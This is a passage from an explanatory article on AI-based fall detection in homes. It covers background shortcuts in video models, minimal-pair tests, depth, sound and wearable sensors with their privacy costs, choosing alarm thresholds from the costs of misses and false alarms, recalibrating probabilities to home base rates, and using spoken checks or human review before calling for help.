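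Developers can also train a network to rely more on movement. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a main branch alongside a second branch, which received shuffled frames or copies of a single frame and so could learn little except what the scene looks like. They penalised the main branch if its representation depended statistically on the second branch's, or if a classifier could identify the scene from the main branch's representation.

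This reduced the network's reliance on the background only modestly. In the earlier test on 32 actions, one version kept 66.5% of its accuracy on clips without the person, down from 77.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips also fell, from 80.9% to 73.9%. On a broader set of 101 actions, the same version lost almost no accuracy on ordinary clips, and it named the person's action in 25.5% of clips with a swapped background, up from 19.6%. Taken too far, this method makes the network lose useful evidence such as the toy sword, just as removing the background does.

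Minimal Video Pairs tests whether models can detect such differences by using the same question for two nearly identical videos with different correct answers. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that this prevents a model from succeeding on appearance alone. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model at the time scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap.

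Predictive video models, such as VideoMAE, learn by filling in missing parts of a video, which may lead them to represent movement. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tests what different kinds of video model represent by keeping each network's weights fixed and training a small classifier on its representations. The classifier labels each video in a minimal pair as physically plausible or not, and a pair counts as correct only if both labels are right. This test can show whether a representation keeps a small difference that a new last layer could use. But the girl's game and a real fall both obey the laws of physics, so a network could pass the test and still confuse them.

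### Depth, sound and wearable sensors

A depth camera measures distances, so it can show whether someone is on the floor or the sofa, and how fast they went down. That would rule out some false alarms, but not the one for the girl playing dead, because she is on the floor too. A motion sensor on the body works even when the person is behind the sofa, as long as they wear it. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which call alarms were widely available but went unused in most falls.

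Sound can reveal a thud or laughter, but a thud doesn't prove that a fall was accidental. With an older instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported both clips of someone deliberately lying down on the floor as falls when it had the soundtrack, and neither when it didn't. Microphones alone can also raise many false alarms. One earlier detector raised 32 an hour, and estimating the height of each sound's source reduced this to 5 an hour, or 120 a day.

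Adding sensors also reduces privacy. A microphone records private conversations, and the system that Junca and Junca tested sends them to a commercial model. Junca and Junca note that some places require the consent of everyone recorded. Lower resolution gives more privacy, but halving the width and height of the laboratory videos, to 16 by 12 pixels, reduced Gemini's detection rate for the two test people's falls from 69% to 48%.

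### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a clip shows a fall, C_miss the cost of missing a fall and C_false the cost of a false alarm. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

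which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

Suppose a home camera records 2,130 clips over several years of people going down to the floor, and 20 show falls. A well-calibrated model gives 10 clips a 90% probability of showing a fall, 20 clips 20%, 100 clips 5% and the other 2,000 clips 0.1%. These groups contain 9, 4, 5 and 2 falls, respectively. The last two columns give the total cost, counting each false alarm as 1.

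| Threshold | Falls missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 99 | Cost if a miss counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 1 | 1,090 | 34 |
| 10% | 7 | 17 | 710 | 38 |
| 1% | 2 | 112 | 310 | 118 |

The 1% threshold suits an older person who lives alone. In the study of people over 90, about 80% of those who fell were unable to get up without help at least once, and more than 80% of the falls happened when the person was alone. A higher threshold suits a child at play, because most of her falls are harmless and an adult is usually close enough to hear her cry.

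Setting a different threshold for each person can produce the right alarms even when the system scores a game higher than a real fall. In the earlier example, the girl's game scored 67% and her grandfather's collapse scored 40%. A threshold of 75% for her and 1% for him would raise an alarm only for him. But the system would have to recognise who is on the floor, and it would miss a fall that really hurt the girl if that also scored 67%.

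The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate for the home. Suppose that half the clips in a training set show falls, and the model gives a new clip a 90% probability of showing a fall, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one clip in 1,000 shows a fall at home, and falls and other clips otherwise look the same there as in training, the correct odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A 1% threshold at home therefore corresponds to about 91% on the model's scale. A developer who set the model's threshold to 1% would give the family far too many false alarms.

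False alarms also make people less likely to respond. With the 1% threshold, the system reports 18 of the 20 falls. If the 112 false alarms lead the father to ignore half of all alerts, he responds to only about 9 of those falls, the same number as with the 25% threshold if he responds to every alert.

Neither choosing a better threshold nor declining to answer when confidence is low helps with a confident mistake, such as a 99% score for falling when the girl is playing.

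### Checking before calling for help

A spoken "Are you okay?" is less disruptive than an alarm, so a system can ask at a lower probability of a fall than it would need to send an alarm. At the 1% threshold in the example, the system would ask 130 times over several years, after 18 real falls and 112 false detections. If someone answers that all is well after 100 of the false detections and none of the real falls, the father gets 30 alarms instead of 130.

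The question works whatever caused the system's mistake, even if no developer anticipated it. It fails if a child playing dead stays silent, or if the grandfather says out of habit that he is fine. It also can't help with the two falls that scored below the threshold, because the system never asks about them.

A person can review the clip instead. When Gemini reported a laboratory fall, its explanation gave the time to within a second in 276 of 279 cases, so a reviewer could go straight to the right moment. The father would recognise his daughter's game at once, but a stranger at a monitoring centre might not. The stranger would also be watching the family's private life. A reviewer who receives only the reported falls can't find the ones the system missed.

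Running the model costs money and delays any review of the clip. Gemini took more than 21 seconds for half of the home clips and more than 74 seconds for a tenth of them. Each home clip cost about 0.9 cents, or roughly $1.14 a day at 125 clips. Asking twice and reporting a fall if either answer was a fall raised the share of laboratory falls detected from 67% to 72%. This added no false alarms in the 499 clips of other behaviour, but it doubled the number of requests.

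Junca and Junca also recommend separating what the model observes from what the system does about it. The model would report where the person ended up, whether the landing was visible and when it happened. Ordinary code would decide whether to ask, call or wait, using rules that suit the room. A camera behind a bed could have a different rule from one on a bookshelf, with no change to the model's instruction. Changing the instruction might lead the model to reject visible falls elsewhere.

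In the home clip of someone dropping behind the bed, Gemini reported a fall even though it also recorded that the person ended up out of view. Code would have applied the rule against such reports every time, but it can't correct a false observation. The older instruction required ten observations before the verdict, and Gemini still reported both deliberate lie-downs as falls.

They also recommend asking the model separately whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long. Code could then start the spoken check after two minutes, whether or not the model had reported a fall. This could help the grandfather even if the system had mistaken his slide off the sofa for lying down. However, he would wait two minutes longer for help, and the girl would have to answer the spoken check whenever she lay on the carpet for more than two minutes.
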